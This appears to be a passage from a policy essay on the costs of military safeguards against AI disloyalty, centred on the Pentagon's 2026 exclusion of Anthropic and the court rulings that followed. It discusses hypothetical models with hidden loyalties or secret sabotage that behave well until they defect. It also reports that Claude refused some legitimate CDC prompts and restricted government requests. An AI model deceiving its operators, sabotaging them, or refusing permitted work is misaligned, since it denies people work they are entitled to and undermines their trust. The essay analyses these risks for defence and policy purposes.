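A Pentagon security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before allowing it to support top-secret projects, according to an August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The agency was vetting the company rather than any one model. The government may not have gone without the technology for those 18 months, because American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024.

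The Pentagon and the companies that run its cloud computers then test each new Claude model further. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

They have to repeat this work often because they cannot patch Claude as they would ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. If a developer released a better model every six months and testing took three, the army would be one model behind half the time. An enemy that skipped the tests would avoid this delay, but it would be more likely to discover its model's faults in battle.

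Only part of this delay comes from suspecting disloyalty, since an army would want to test even an entirely trustworthy model for ordinary mistakes. It is also unclear how long the tests should take. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that armies' certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer little guidance on AI, and that no binding standards govern how armies validate it. A short delay may therefore mean only that an army tested very little.

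Human approval also takes time, but the two-minute figure in the earlier comparison with commissars was invented. To get a real one, an army would have to time its operators in a realistic exercise, and count how many sound recommendations they rejected and how many bad ones they let through. A short delay is not necessarily a good sign, because an operator who approves everything within seconds provides almost no protection. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list commanders who defer to faulty AI advice among the risks of military AI.

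### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is the clearest case of a government giving up AI it valued. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of these limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

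On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave them three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a company that endangers national security would not normally be treated as essential to it.

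Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed within days. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. By his account, the company had wanted officials to call it in real time whenever they needed an exception to its limits.

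Anthropic denied that it had a kill switch and replied that its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill without human control, and it feared that AI surveillance would collect more about Americans than its users intended. It had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation in question, and had offered to help the military move to another supplier.

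By the time the District Court ruled for Anthropic in August, the government had backed away from its argument about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for the exclusion, which the court treated as punishment for the company's views.

In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The court also thought that the disagreement over the military operation had left the Pentagon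 unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

The two courts applied different laws. The District Court considered a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the appeals court considered one that covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The second law more easily fits a supplier that is open about its restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

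The exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

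### How open limits differ from hidden disloyalty

When a supplier states its limits, an army can plan around them. The Pentagon knew which two uses Anthropic had ruled out, so it could have bought another model for those and kept Claude for the rest. An army couldn't plan this way around a model with a secret loyalty, because the model might work perfectly until it acted on that loyalty.

Restrictions a company trains into a model are harder to plan around than terms in a contract, because the company can describe them in general but nobody can list every request the model will refuse. The government's case is stronger here, since an unexpected refusal in battle could get people killed even if nobody intended the refusal. Testing would catch some of these refusals, and a version built for military users should have fewer of them.

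The government later feared hidden disloyalty, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model even if it accepted all the Pentagon's terms. The District Court pointed out that many other suppliers could do the same. Replacing Anthropic makes the Pentagon safer from secret sabotage only if the new suppliers are more trustworthy or their models are easier to inspect.

### What the Pentagon gave up

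It is hard to say how much performance the Pentagon lost by removing Claude. The $200 million was the most it would have paid Anthropic and doesn't measure the value of Claude's work. Hegseth praised Claude while negotiating to keep it, and Michael praised its replacements after removing it, so both had reasons besides performance for their praise. A fair test would give Claude and the replacements the same military tasks.

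The government's interest in Mythos suggests that it did not think every Anthropic model was easy to replace. According to news reports cited by the District Court, the National Security Agency, part of the Defence Department, began using Mythos in April, about a month after the formal designation.

Other companies were also harmed. Trade associations told the District Court that their members had lost contracts and that some had to redesign products containing Claude. The Pentagon would have done much less damage to its own suppliers if it had simply stopped buying Claude. Instead, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The government later conceded that no law allowed such an order.

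### Which safeguards look cheap?

Training a model to protect its principal seems to reduce performance least, since it improved the agents' work and did no visible harm to their other skills. But it protects mainly against outsiders. Removing dangerous knowledge seems to hurt performance mainly in units that need that knowledge. The effect of dropping a supplier depends on how good the alternatives are. Testing clearly takes time, though much of it would be worth doing even on a loyal model. The effect of requiring human approval is the most uncertain.

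An army would probably use several of these safeguards at once, and small losses in performance can add up. If each of four safeguards reduced a system's performance by 5 percent and their effects multiplied, together they would reduce it by almost 19 percent. The total could be lower, because one round of testing can look for many faults, or higher, if a model with less knowledge also needs more human supervision.
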